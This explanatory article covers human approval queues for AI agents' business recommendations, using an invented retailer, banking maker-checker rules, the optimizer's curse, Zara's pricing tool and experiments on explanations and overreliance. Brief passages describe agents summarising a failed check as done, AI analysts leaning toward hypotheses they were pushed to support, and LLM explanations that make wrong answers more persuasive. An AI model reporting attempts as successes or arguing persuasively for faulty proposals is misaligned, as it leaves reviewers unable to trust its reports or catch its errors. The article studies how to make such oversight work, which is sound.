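# Human approval of business recommendations prepared by AI agents, and who is accountable for the decision

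## What is an approval queue, and what does it mean to be accountable?

An approval queue is a list of proposed business decisions waiting for a person to approve, edit or reject them. Companies have long used these queues for loans, large payments and purchase orders prepared by employees, and many now use them for proposals from AI agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and data, rather than answering a single question. For example, a retailer's agent might study sales every night and propose price cuts, and a manufacturer's agent might propose orders for parts. Each proposal is a recommendation, meaning a decision that takes effect only if a person or a rule accepts it.

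The reviewer is the person who approves, edits or rejects a recommendation. The process owner is the named manager who decides what the agent may propose, under what limits, and whether it keeps running. The provider is the company that supplies an AI system, and the deployer is the company that uses it in its own business. A company that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer.

Approval queues are attractive because software does the slow work of analysis while a person stays answerable for the result. Keeping a person answerable is harder than it looks, partly because "answerable" has several meanings and partly because people can approve a decision they have not understood.

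### One recommendation, from analysis to later checking

Consider a retailer whose agent sends 600 price-cut proposals a week to two reviewers. The retailer is invented, and so are all its figures.

One night the agent checks the sales records, warehouse stock and competitors' prices, and finds that a garden chair is selling too slowly to clear before autumn. It proposes cutting the price from 60 euros to 48. It attaches its reasons and an impact analysis, which is an estimate of what a recommendation would change compared with doing nothing, and how uncertain that estimate is. For the chair, this might be 400 euros of extra profit, with a plausible range from 100 to 700. The proposal then goes through routing, the rule that decides which recommendations go to a person, and to whom. This retailer routes everything to a person, so the proposal joins the queue. A reviewer studies it for five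 minutes and approves it, and the pricing system then changes the price. If the reviewer had rejected the cut or changed the new price to 54 euros, that would have been an override. A month later, an analyst compares the chair's actual sales with the estimate. The process owner uses many such comparisons to decide whether to widen or narrow the agent's limits.

A sound proposal gains the retailer 400 euros on average. Four per cent of the proposals are faulty, and each of these loses 5,000 euros if it takes effect. Each week brings 576 sound proposals and 24 faulty ones, so without review the retailer gains 576 × 400 − 24 × 5,000 = 110,400 euros. A review takes five minutes and costs 5 euros, so reviewing everything takes 50 hours a week, or 25 for each reviewer, and costs 3,000 euros. If the reviewers made no mistakes, they would stop the 24 faulty proposals and approve the rest, and the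 retailer would gain 230,400 − 3,000 = 227,400 euros. Review is therefore worth at most 117,000 euros a week.

The reviewers capture more of that sum if they have a higher catch rate, the share of faulty recommendations they stop, and fewer false rejections, the sound recommendations they turn down. The approval rate, the share of recommendations they accept, is easier to count but reveals little by itself. With an approval rate of 96%, the reviewers could have stopped exactly the 24 faulty cuts, or they could have stopped 24 sound ones, in which case the week yields 97,800 euros, less than it would with no reviewers.

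Quarkus' *Human-in-the-Loop Pattern*, a tutorial for a Java programming framework, implements the same sequence in working code. An agent at a fictional car-rental company proposes whether to scrap, sell, donate or keep a damaged car. If the car is worth more than 15,000 dollars, the process stops and a person sees its condition, its estimated value, the proposed action and the agent's reasoning. Approval triggers the action, while rejection sends the car to maintenance or cleaning. If nobody answers within five minutes, the program treats the proposal as rejected. Every queue needs a default for unanswered proposals, and rejecting them also costs money. The retailer forgoes an average of 400 euros for each sound cut that expires unread.

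### What the reviewer can do

The car-rental program lets a reviewer only approve or reject. LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes four options. The software checks each action against a policy before the agent takes it. If the policy calls for review, the software halts the agent and saves the state of the work so that the agent can resume once a decision arrives. The reviewer can approve the action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or respond. A response answers a question the agent has asked, and it replaces the result that a software tool would have returned. LangChain warns developers against using a response to refuse an action, because the model treats it as a sign of success. If a retailer made this mistake, its agent could carry on as though a refused price cut had gone through.

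According to LangChain, large edits to a proposed action may lead the model to reconsider its approach and carry out the action several times. Editing a business recommendation can also make its impact analysis out of date. If a reviewer changes the chair's new price from 48 euros to 54, the attached analysis does not describe the price cut they approved, so somebody has to estimate the effect again or go without an estimate.

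AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes two forms of approval available to companies that build on Amazon's Bedrock Agents service. With "user confirmation", a person sees the name of the proposed operation and its values, and answers yes or no. With "return of control", the service sends the whole proposed operation back to the company's application, which can show it to a person, run checks on it, change it or reject it.

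A reviewer may also want to send a proposal back with a question, such as whether the agent knew that the chair's supplier is about to raise its price. LangChain has no separate option for this; the closest is to reject the proposal with feedback, after which the agent can try again. Products that advertise requests for information may mean requests from the software to a person. Microsoft's *Introducing request for information in Copilot Studio agent flows* describes an automated process that pauses, asks one or more employees for input, and resumes when they have supplied it. Microsoft gives the example of a loan application that waits while compliance officers provide income verification. At that point, the officers are only supplying missing information and have not been asked whether the loan is a good idea.

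### Approving, watching and setting the rules

In the setup described so far, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. Engineers call this having a human "in the loop". With a human "on the loop", the agent acts at once while a person watches and can intervene. The retailer could let every price cut go live immediately and give its reviewers a screen of recent changes with a button that restores the old price. The button would not recover goods already sold at the wrong price, so this approach suits decisions whose errors show quickly and are easy to undo. OpenAI used a version of it for Operator, its web-browsing agent, which required the user's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email.

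A person may also only set the rules. The retailer's process owner, for example, might decide that cuts of less than 10% need no individual review. LangChain lets developers attach such a condition to any type of action. The software tests the condition again when the agent resumes after a pause. If the result has changed, the software ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection, and the action goes ahead, so a badly written rule can override the reviewer's decision.

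AWS describes a related mechanism called a standing approval, in which a reviewer approves a pattern of operations once and later operations that fit the pattern proceed without a new request. The reviewer therefore judges the pattern in advance rather than each operation. AWS advises companies to limit each standing approval to a narrow kind of operation, to keep it revocable, and never to approve a whole type of operation without limits on its content.

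Most companies will mix these arrangements, so it matters how they choose which cases go to a person. In the Quarkus tutorial, people approve decisions about expensive cars, while an agent decides about cheap ones alone. A separate pricing agent estimates what each car is worth, so the safeguard depends on the accuracy of that estimate. If the pricing agent values a $20,000 car at $12,000, no person sees the case.

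### Older roots: decision support and the two-person rule in banks

The idea that a computer should prepare a manager's decision is about sixty years old. In 1966 Michael Scott Morton, a doctoral researcher at Harvard, studied how computers and analytical models could help managers with a recurring planning decision. In 1971 he and Anthony Gorry used the name "decision support system" for software that helps with decisions nobody can fully specify as a procedure. The software was meant to extend managers' abilities and leave the judgment to them. The manager chose the question, tried out alternatives on the model and drew the conclusion. An agent that fills an approval queue takes over most of this work. It chooses the problem, compares the options and selects one before a person gets involved.

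That division of labour looks more like an old banking rule under which one person prepares a transaction and another approves it. Kayhan (2024), a fraud-risk executive at Citi, calls the person who creates the request the "maker" and the person who checks and approves it the "checker". The rule is standard among bank supervisors. The 2024 Basel Core Principles for banking supervision, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), include this "four-eyes principle" among the controls that banks must have. In the United States, under the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Wire Transfers* (2024), examiners consider whether a bank separates the people who set up access rights, those who originate payment orders and those who approve them. The main US system for such transfers settles them immediately and irrevocably, so a check made afterwards may be too late. Under the Reserve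 Bank of India's *Cybersecurity, Technology* (2026) directions, urban co-operative banks must put sensitive or high-value transactions through maker-checker controls.

The rule guards banks against both mistakes and dishonesty. Kayhan stresses that everybody makes a mistake sooner or later, and a second person may notice it. Supervisors also worry that one person with conflicting duties can manipulate the figures or conceal a loss. The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision. In a draft of its September 1998 framework on internal control, published by BIS, it reported that supervisors who review major losses from poor controls typically find inadequate separation of duties among the main causes.

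The comparison applies only partly to AI agents. An agent can take the maker's place, and a human checker can still catch its errors. But a human maker has a job and a reputation to lose, and a manager can ask them to explain a careless request. These pressures improve the work before it reaches the checker. An agent is under none of them, and a single flaw in its data or instructions can recur in hundreds of proposals in the same week. More of the burden therefore falls on the checker and on whoever let the agent make proposals.

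### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

In the same draft, the Basel Committee wrote that requiring approval above certain limits makes the right level of management aware of a transaction and "helps to establish accountability". Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Suppose the retailer's agent misplaces a decimal point, a reviewer approves the proposal, and a coffee machine worth 500 euros sells for 50 until the loss reaches 5,000 euros. The process owner never saw the proposal but must still explain to the commercial director why the agent was able to propose a 90% cut, and the director may withdraw the agent from use.

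Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame or praise, which depends largely on what the person knew and could have done. A reviewer who notices the misplaced decimal point but approves the cut anyway to leave early deserves blame, even if a colleague restores the price before anyone buys and no manager ever asks about it. Philosophers disagree about the harder cases, in which the reviewer noticed nothing.

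Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. If a consumer authority fines the retailer for advertising an approved price cut with a false "previous price", the retailer has to pay even if none of its employees meant to mislead anyone.

An approval record mainly serves accountability, because it shows whom to question about a decision. AWS recommends that companies log the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the answer, the operation under review and the decision. Such a log can still contain almost no justification. The Quarkus program has a field for the reviewer's reason, but if the reviewer leaves it blank, the program writes "No reason provided" and proceeds.

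An approval can lose its value in this way through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, or approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with many requests for approval. Both are a risk at the retailer, because a reviewer who approves every proposal will be right 96% of the time. If both reviewers approved everything while the company still paid for five minutes per proposal, the week would yield 107,400 euros, 3,000 less than with no review, and a named person would have approved each of the 24 faulty cuts.

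## What should an agent's recommendation contain?

A reviewer can stop an error only if the proposal makes it visible. A misplaced decimal point is easy to see when the old and new prices stand side by side. A price cut based on last month's stock count looks sound unless the proposal gives the date of the count.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the information shown to approvers affects their decisions. In the study, 80 volunteers approved or denied the actions of an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the actions broke a rule the user had set. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from raw invoices. Volunteers who saw a short description approved 55.0% of the forbidden actions. Those who also saw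 the exact file and recipient approved 43.3%, and those who saw the user's rule and a log of the agent's earlier steps as well approved 32.5%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, plus an explanation of their combined consequence, and approved 24.2%, though this last improvement may be due to chance. Between the barest screen and the fullest, the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and approvals of legitimate actions fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. The exact percentages probably do not apply to business proposals, because a broken rule is easier to recognise than a poor price.

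### The parts, and the errors they expose

Every proposal should begin with the exact change: the product, the old and new values, and where and when the new value applies. This exposes wrong units and wrong scope, such as a cut meant for one shop that would apply to all of them. The software should copy these details from the operation that will actually run, because the agent's description of it may be wrong. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) presents a review screen for programming agents that lists the affected files, shows each change in context and lets the user approve changes separately. The paper demonstrates the screen on three tasks but includes no user study, so it illustrates the format without showing that it works.

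A recommendation should include alternatives, including doing nothing, so that the reviewer can spot a choice that looks good only because there is nothing to compare it with. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) gave 48 people with some statistical training the results of data analyses and measured how far their opinions moved. Some results were deliberately extreme and shown alone, while others came with alternative analyses of the same data. On a scale from 0 (ignoring a result) to 1 (adopting it fully), the alternatives reduced the weight people gave to extreme results by 0.28. People rarely thought of alternatives themselves, and only six named a specific one when asked what they would try next. Looking at the alternatives took 138 seconds longer, almost half of the five minutes the retailer allows for a review. Three alternatives worked nearly as well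 as nine, so a short list should be enough.

The proposal should also state what the business would lose by doing nothing. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that decision makers write down the losses they expect from declining or delaying. The paper is about decisions to release AI systems, but the same note would help a reviewer who is tempted to postpone a price cut until next week.

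A recommendation needs a source and a date for each claim. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) distinguishes planned steps from executed ones, and attempts from successes. If an agent opens a competitor's website and gets an error page, it has only attempted to check the price, but this can easily become "checked competitors' prices" in a summary.

Correct data can support opposite conclusions. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets. Even among the 67% of runs that passed an AI auditor's review, the estimated effects on one question ranged from negative to positive. Analysts strongly encouraged to find support for a hypothesis were 34 to 66 percentage points more likely to find it than analysts told the hypothesis was implausible. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents tested hypotheses about one set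 of stock-market data, and a single choice of method could account for nearly all of the variation in their estimates. A proposal should therefore name the choice of method that most affects its result. The process owner should also keep the agent's instructions on file, since an agent told to "find profitable price cuts" may lean towards finding them.

A recommendation should list side effects, because a gain for one team may create problems for another. A cheaper garden chair may take buyers from the folding chair beside it and leave the warehouse with more bulky boxes to deliver. The recommendation should also include a note on reversibility, which helps the reviewer decide how much care the proposal deserves. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies agents' actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. For a price cut, the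 note should cover sales already made as well as the price itself.

The proposal should also list what the agent could not check, because a fluent explanation can hide gaps. The monitoring software that Hossain and colleagues built has a separate verdict of "unknown", so that missing evidence never counts as permission. If several agents worked on a proposal and one objected, the reviewer should also see the objection. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) includes risk concerns and dissenting views in the decision record.

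A recommendation should have an expiry date so that people don't approve it after it has stopped making sense. It should also lapse before that date if the facts behind it change. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a $7,200 revision to a claim stops a payment that the software had already allowed, and someone has to decide again. A price cut should lapse in the same way if the stock or the supplier's price changes before the cut takes effect.

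For the garden chair, a complete recommendation might read as follows.

| Part | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Exact change | Cut the price from 60 to 48 euros in all shops and online, from Monday, for the last ten weeks of the season |
| Alternatives | Keep 60 euros: no gain or loss. Cut to 54: gain of 260 euros. Cut to 42: gain of 150 euros |
| Evidence | 100 chairs in stock (warehouse count, last night); four sold a week (till records, last four weeks); competitors charge 46 to 52 euros (three websites, last night); response to price cuts from a randomised test on garden furniture last summer |
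| Predicted effect | 400 euros more profit than at 60 euros; 90% range from 100 to 700 |
| Correction for selection | Raw estimate of 520 euros, lowered to 400 because the agent picks out products that look promising |
| Worst plausible case | The cut attracts no new buyers: loss of 480 euros |
| Side effects | Eight fewer folding chairs sold, costing 80 euros (already subtracted); four more bulky deliveries a week |
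| Reversibility | The old price can return within an hour; sales made at 48 euros are final |
| Not checked | Whether the supplier would take back unsold chairs; the weather beyond ten days |
| Track record | Sales fell within the predicted range for 176 of the last 200 garden cuts |
| Expiry | Friday at 18:00, or earlier if the stock, the supplier's price or a competitor's price changes |

### How the agent arrives at 400 euros

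Impact analysis starts from a baseline, which is what would happen without the change. At 60 euros, the retailer expects to sell 40 chairs in ten weeks and the other 60 to a clearance dealer for 24 euros each, for a total of 40 × 60 + 60 × 24 = 3,840 euros. At 48 euros, it expects to sell 80 chairs and pass 20 to the dealer, for a total of 80 × 48 + 20 × 24 = 4,320 euros. The retailer has already paid for the chairs, so their cost is the same either way. The difference is 480 euros, and subtracting 80 for lost sales of folding chairs leaves a gain of 400. A proposal that promised "4,320 euros in revenue" would be accurate but wouldn't show the effect of the price cut, since the retailer would take in 3,840 euros without it.

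The 400 euros is a causal effect, meaning the difference that the price cut itself makes. A forecast only predicts what will happen, and it can be right when the causal estimate is badly wrong. Suppose the agent had no randomised test and relied on old sales records, in which chairs sold at twice the usual rate whenever they cost 48 euros. Those weeks may also have been the hottest of the year. If another hot summer is coming, the forecast of 80 sales at 48 euros could be exactly right even though the retailer would have sold 60 chairs at full price. The baseline would then be 60 × 60 + 40 × 24 = 4,560 euros, and the cut would lose 240 euros even before counting the effect on folding chairs. A reviewer should ask where the estimated response to the price comes from. The best source is a randomised test, because chance decides which products get the lower price, so the weather cannot favour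 either group.

The recommendation should also give a range for the estimated effect. A 90% range should contain the true effect nine times out of ten. For the chair, the range from 100 to 700 euros corresponds to sales of roughly 68 to 92 chairs. The agent should calculate the range from data, because language models tend to be overconfident when they state one without calculating it. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models for rough numerical estimates, and the models' 99% ranges contained the true answer only 65% of the time. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), eleven models estimated population statistics, and their 95% ranges were right in only 9% to 44% of cases. Both studies corrected this with conformal prediction, which uses errors on past cases to set the width of new ranges. If the retailer's "90%" ranges have contained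 only 60% of past results, its analyst can widen them until they would have contained 90%.

The worst plausible case is the outcome if a central assumption fails. If the lower price attracts nobody new, the retailer gives up 12 euros on each of the 40 chairs it would have sold anyway, a loss of 480 euros. This loss is well outside the 90% range, which reflects only the uncertainty the agent has measured and assumes that the inputs are correct. A faulty proposal costs this retailer 5,000 euros, usually because of an error that no statistical range covers, such as a false stock count or a price in the wrong currency. Pairing the estimate with a limit therefore makes sense, for example one that restores the old price if more than 20 chairs sell in a day.

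When many estimates are added up, an error they share can distort the total far more than their independent errors do. Suppose the retailer approves 576 price cuts in a week, each with an estimated gain of 400 euros and a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 200 euros. The estimated total gain is 230,400 euros. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the standard error of the total is only 200 × √576 = 4,800 euros. But if the agent overrates customers' response to lower prices and every estimate is 100 euros too high, those errors don't cancel, and the total is 57,600 euros too high.

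The proposals may also affect one another. A price cut on the garden chair might gain 400 euros alone and one on the folding chair 300, but together they might gain only 450, because the two products compete for the same buyers. Companies that test many website changes still often add up the separate effects. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, defend this as a reasonable approximation when the tests are independent and each effect is small. Twenty price cuts on garden furniture in the same week meet neither condition, so the agent should estimate their effect together.

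### Why the best-looking proposal is usually overestimated

Suppose the agent compares ten possible price cuts, each of which would gain the retailer 400 euros. Its estimates of the gains have a standard error of 200 euros and are too high as often as they are too low. It then proposes the cut with the highest estimate. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimate for the proposed cut averages 400 + 1.54 × 200 = 708 euros, although the retailer would gain only 400.

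*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. It can occur even when every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favours those that happen to be too high. The effect shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than one might expect. With three equally good options, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard errors on average. If the true values lie one standard error apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time, and the average shortfall is still 0.54 standard errors. The original article gave this last figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

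The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average of similar options, which statisticians call shrinkage. Let the true gains of the ten cuts now vary around 400 euros with a standard deviation of 200, while the standard error of each estimate remains 200. The estimates then vary for both reasons, with a standard deviation of √(200² + 200²) = 283 euros, and the highest averages about 835. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much of the variation is real:

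weight = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance) = 200² ÷ (200² + 200²) = ½

Half of the variation is noise, so the agent should move the estimate halfway back to the mean, to 400 + ½ × (835 − 400) ≈ 618 euros. The chosen cut's actual gain is also 618 euros on average.

The cut with the highest estimate is still a good choice here, since it gains 218 euros more than a cut picked at random. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse lies in the inflated forecast, not in bad decisions. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, note that in experiments the loss from deploying the wrong option depends only on which option the manager picks, not on its estimate. They found no correction that was best for every purpose. The uncorrected estimate did well when the options differed greatly, but when they were similar it was better to choose the winner on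 one part of the data and estimate its value on another.

Shrinkage can change the decision when some estimates are more precise than others. Suppose one cut has an estimated gain of 900 euros with a standard error of 400, and another has an estimated gain of 700 with a standard error of 100. With the same spread of true values as before, the first estimate gets a weight of 0.2 and shrinks to 500 euros, while the second gets a weight of 0.8 and shrinks only to 640, which makes the second cut the better choice. An agent that ranks its proposals by raw estimates will tend to put the least certain ones at the top of the queue.

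Mudd and colleagues tested shrinkage at Meta on 167 randomised experiments that the company had repeated on new samples. Using the unadjusted first results to predict the repeats gave an average error of 1.280 (in thousandths). Shrinking all the results by a common rule reduced this to 1.121. A more flexible rule, which barely changes very large effects, reduced it to 1.012, about 21% below the unadjusted error. Shrinkage needs a record of similar past cases, so a retailer with 600 proposals a week could soon use it, but a company considering its first factory closure could not.

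### Scoring predictions against results

To find out whether its agent's estimates deserve trust, a company has to save each prediction before the result is known. Some agents that improve software already do this. In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026), an agent writes down the expected effect of each change, tests the change, and then corrects its beliefs. The retailer's analyst can do the same with sales predictions. The average error shows whether the predictions are systematically too high, but large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. An agent that is 300 euros too high half the time and 300 too low the other half has an average error of zero. The analyst should also track the typical size of the errors and the share of results that fall within the predicted ranges.

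The results in a recommendation have to come from data that the agent did not use to choose its proposal. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored better on a small test. When the same 16 test questions were reused throughout, the final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. An agent that tries hundreds of pricing rules on the same two months of sales faces the same problem.

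Even fresh results don't show what would have happened without a price cut. If the retailer sells 80 chairs at 48 euros, its analyst knows that the sales forecast was right but not how many chairs would have sold at 60. The retailer can estimate the average effect of its cuts with a randomised holdout, in which it approves cuts as usual, then picks some by lottery and leaves those prices unchanged. If it approves 576 sound cuts a week and holds back 30 of them, after ten weeks it can compare 300 unchanged products with 5,460 discounted ones. If profit varies between products with a standard deviation of 1,000 euros, the standard error of the difference is about 59 euros. That would be precise enough to show if cuts predicted to gain an average of 620 euros actually gained 400, but it would not show whether cutting the price of a particular chair raised profit.

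The holdout costs 30 × 400 = 12,000 euros a week in lost gains, so the retailer may want to run it only occasionally. Assigning products to the holdout group at random also gives misleading results when the products compete, because a discount on the garden chair lowers sales of a folding chair in the holdout group. It is then better to randomise by shop.

### What Zara's managers did with good recommendations

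Managers may approve faulty recommendations, but they may also reject sound ones. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines this at Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, whose country managers cut prices week by week in clearance sales. In 2008, Zara piloted a tool that forecast demand and recommended the prices with the highest expected revenue. Clearance revenue rose by 5.8% in the two pilot countries. Zara then introduced the tool elsewhere and left the final price to the managers, expecting them to follow the recommendations because their pay depended on revenue. In the winter sales of 2010, managers accepted 61.0% of the recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the shops, but only 46.4% in franchise countries, where a partner firm ran them.

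When managers departed from the tool's recommendation, they usually cut prices more deeply. The median cut the tool recommended was zero, and the median cut managers chose was 19.9%. Before they had the tool, managers lowered a price whenever the stock looked likely to outlast the season, and they merged price groups so that they had fewer prices to set. The tool's screen still displayed stock and the speed of sales prominently, although leaving some clothes unsold can earn the most revenue. Managers departed from the recommendation more often when a product's stock would last longer, which fits the idea that they were still following the old rule.

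Workload had opposite effects in the two groups. In countries with Zara's own shops, each additional price category in a product group was associated with a 2.6-point rise in the probability that managers departed from the tool's recommendation. In franchise countries it was associated with a 1.5-point fall, though the evidence for this is weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers handed the harder problems to the tool, while the other managers, who worked side by side at headquarters, may have felt they had to prove themselves. A heavy workload can therefore push reviewers back to old habits or towards accepting whatever the tool proposes.

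Zara changed the screen twice. In summer 2011 it added the measure that the tool maximised, clearance revenue as a share of the stock's full-price value. This had no significant effect on adherence, the share of recommended prices that managers accepted. A year later Zara added, as a reference point, the same manager's figure for the same product group and week of the previous year. Compared with managers of Zara's own shops, franchise managers then increased their adherence by about 9.5 percentage points from a baseline of 46.4%. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the tool least, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most.

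A number in an approval queue probably needs a comparison beside it. "400 euros" means more to a reviewer who can see what similar price cuts gained last summer. But Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call these results preliminary, because Zara introduced each change everywhere at once, without a randomised comparison, and the managers of its own shops had helped to design the new screens. Average adherence also stayed below 70% after both changes.

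It is less clear that Zara should have wanted more adherence. The pilot gives good reason to think the tool's prices were better on average. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), a summary from the business school where Sáez de Tejada Cuenca teaches, adds that managers who overrode the tool more often earned less revenue. This is only an association, since a difficult market could cause both. The study used the tool's price as its benchmark and did not measure whether each override gained or lost money, so it does not show how much managers' overrides are worth. A manager who knows about a local holiday missing from the data should override the recommendation.

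If a new screen led the garden-chair retailer's reviewers to approve the 24 faulty cuts, adherence would rise from 96% to 100%, but the company would lose 120,000 euros a week. The retailer should test a new screen by randomly assigning reviewers to the old or new version and comparing the profit from their decisions. Without such a comparison, the 4.7-point fall in adherence among Zara's most obedient franchise managers is hard to interpret, because some of them may have begun to notice when the tool was wrong.

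## Do the agent's reasons help people judge, or only persuade them?

An agent that proposes a price cut usually gives reasons for it. Reading them may help a reviewer notice a bad argument and reject the proposal, but it may also make any proposal look better, so that the reviewer approves more proposals whether they are sound or faulty. The approval rate could rise in either case, so researchers include some wrong advice in their experiments and count separately how often people accept right and wrong advice.

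### Early experiments with explanations

Many early studies reported that explanations helped, because people who received advice with explanations did better than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these studies was far more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. In one study, people trying to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were 51% accurate alone and 75% accurate with the AI's help, but the AI alone was 87% accurate.

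Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer, and for the LSAT it was a short written argument. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. On no task were people significantly more accurate with explanations than with the answer and confidence alone. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations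 made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, they helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes without them.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. In the study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some people saw its suggestion, with an explanation, at once. Others had to make their own choice first and could then revise it, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people without any AI still found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion at once and 27% for those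 in the three slower designs.

This experiment only weakly supports requiring reviewers in an approval queue to decide before they see the agent's recommendation. The 27% figure pools all three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another. Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with the slower designs and 56% with immediate advice, so their gains when the advice was wrong were probably mostly offset by losses when it was right. At the garden-chair retailer, a reviewer who had to set a price unaided would also have to repeat much of the agent's analysis.

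Reading the facts before the agent's argument takes less effort. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people completed three tasks with a chatbot that repeated false information the researchers had planted. The people it misled least tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had checked the chatbot's response, while those it misled most kept going back to its responses. The researchers only observed these habits, so careful people may just be better at both reading and catching errors.

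### Reasons that are cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the disappointing results occur because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without doing either.

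Researchers tested whether an AI's explanations help people catch its mistakes, using mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that chose the right exit 80% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the choice was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the error. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the drawn path made no measurable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In mazes of 50 by 50, which take a lot of work to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. Describing the path in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation. When the software coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer.

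People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correctly solved maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This is a problem for approval queues, where the reviewer does the checking and the company gets most of the benefit. At the retailer, 4% of proposals are faulty and each costs 5,000 euros, so a check that always finds the fault is worth 0.04 × 5,000 = 200 euros on average, none of which goes to the reviewer.

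A reason therefore helps when checking it costs less than redoing the work. Consider two justifications for cutting the price of the garden chair from 60 euros to 48. One is fluent:

"Demand is weakening as the season goes on, and our price looks less and less competitive. A targeted price cut will revive sales and protect our margin before autumn."

The other is checkable:

"The warehouse held 100 chairs last night. At 60 euros each, we sell four a week, so after ten weeks we would have 60 left to sell to a dealer for 24 euros each. Based on last summer's test, we expect to sell 80 at 48 euros. Allowing for lost sales of folding chairs, the price cut pays off if we sell at least 64."

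Suppose 50 of the chairs are already reserved for a hotel. The fluent version reads just as well as before, but with the checkable version the reviewer can open the warehouse record, see the reservation within a minute and recalculate. At 60 euros, the retailer would sell 40 of the remaining chairs and pass ten to the dealer, for 2,640 euros in total. At 48 euros, it would sell all 50 for 2,400 euros, so the price cut would lose 240 euros even before counting the folding chairs. Repeating the agent's whole analysis might take two hours per proposal, or 1,200 hours a week for 600 proposals, and the two reviewers have only 50 hours.

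The maze experiments were a favourable case because the drawn path always exposed the error. A business justification can be easy to check and still omit the fact that matters. Reviewers may also fail to check a reason even when they could. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites experiments in which links to sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers from an AI, although few people inspected the sources. Showing the stock count and its date on the approval screen is probably better than linking to them.

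### Explanations written by language models

Much of the early research used highlighted words, estimated quantities or drawn paths as explanations. Language models can now write an argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of argument on 125 high-school graduates. Each person judged eight AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and half of the answers were wrong. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems.

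| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

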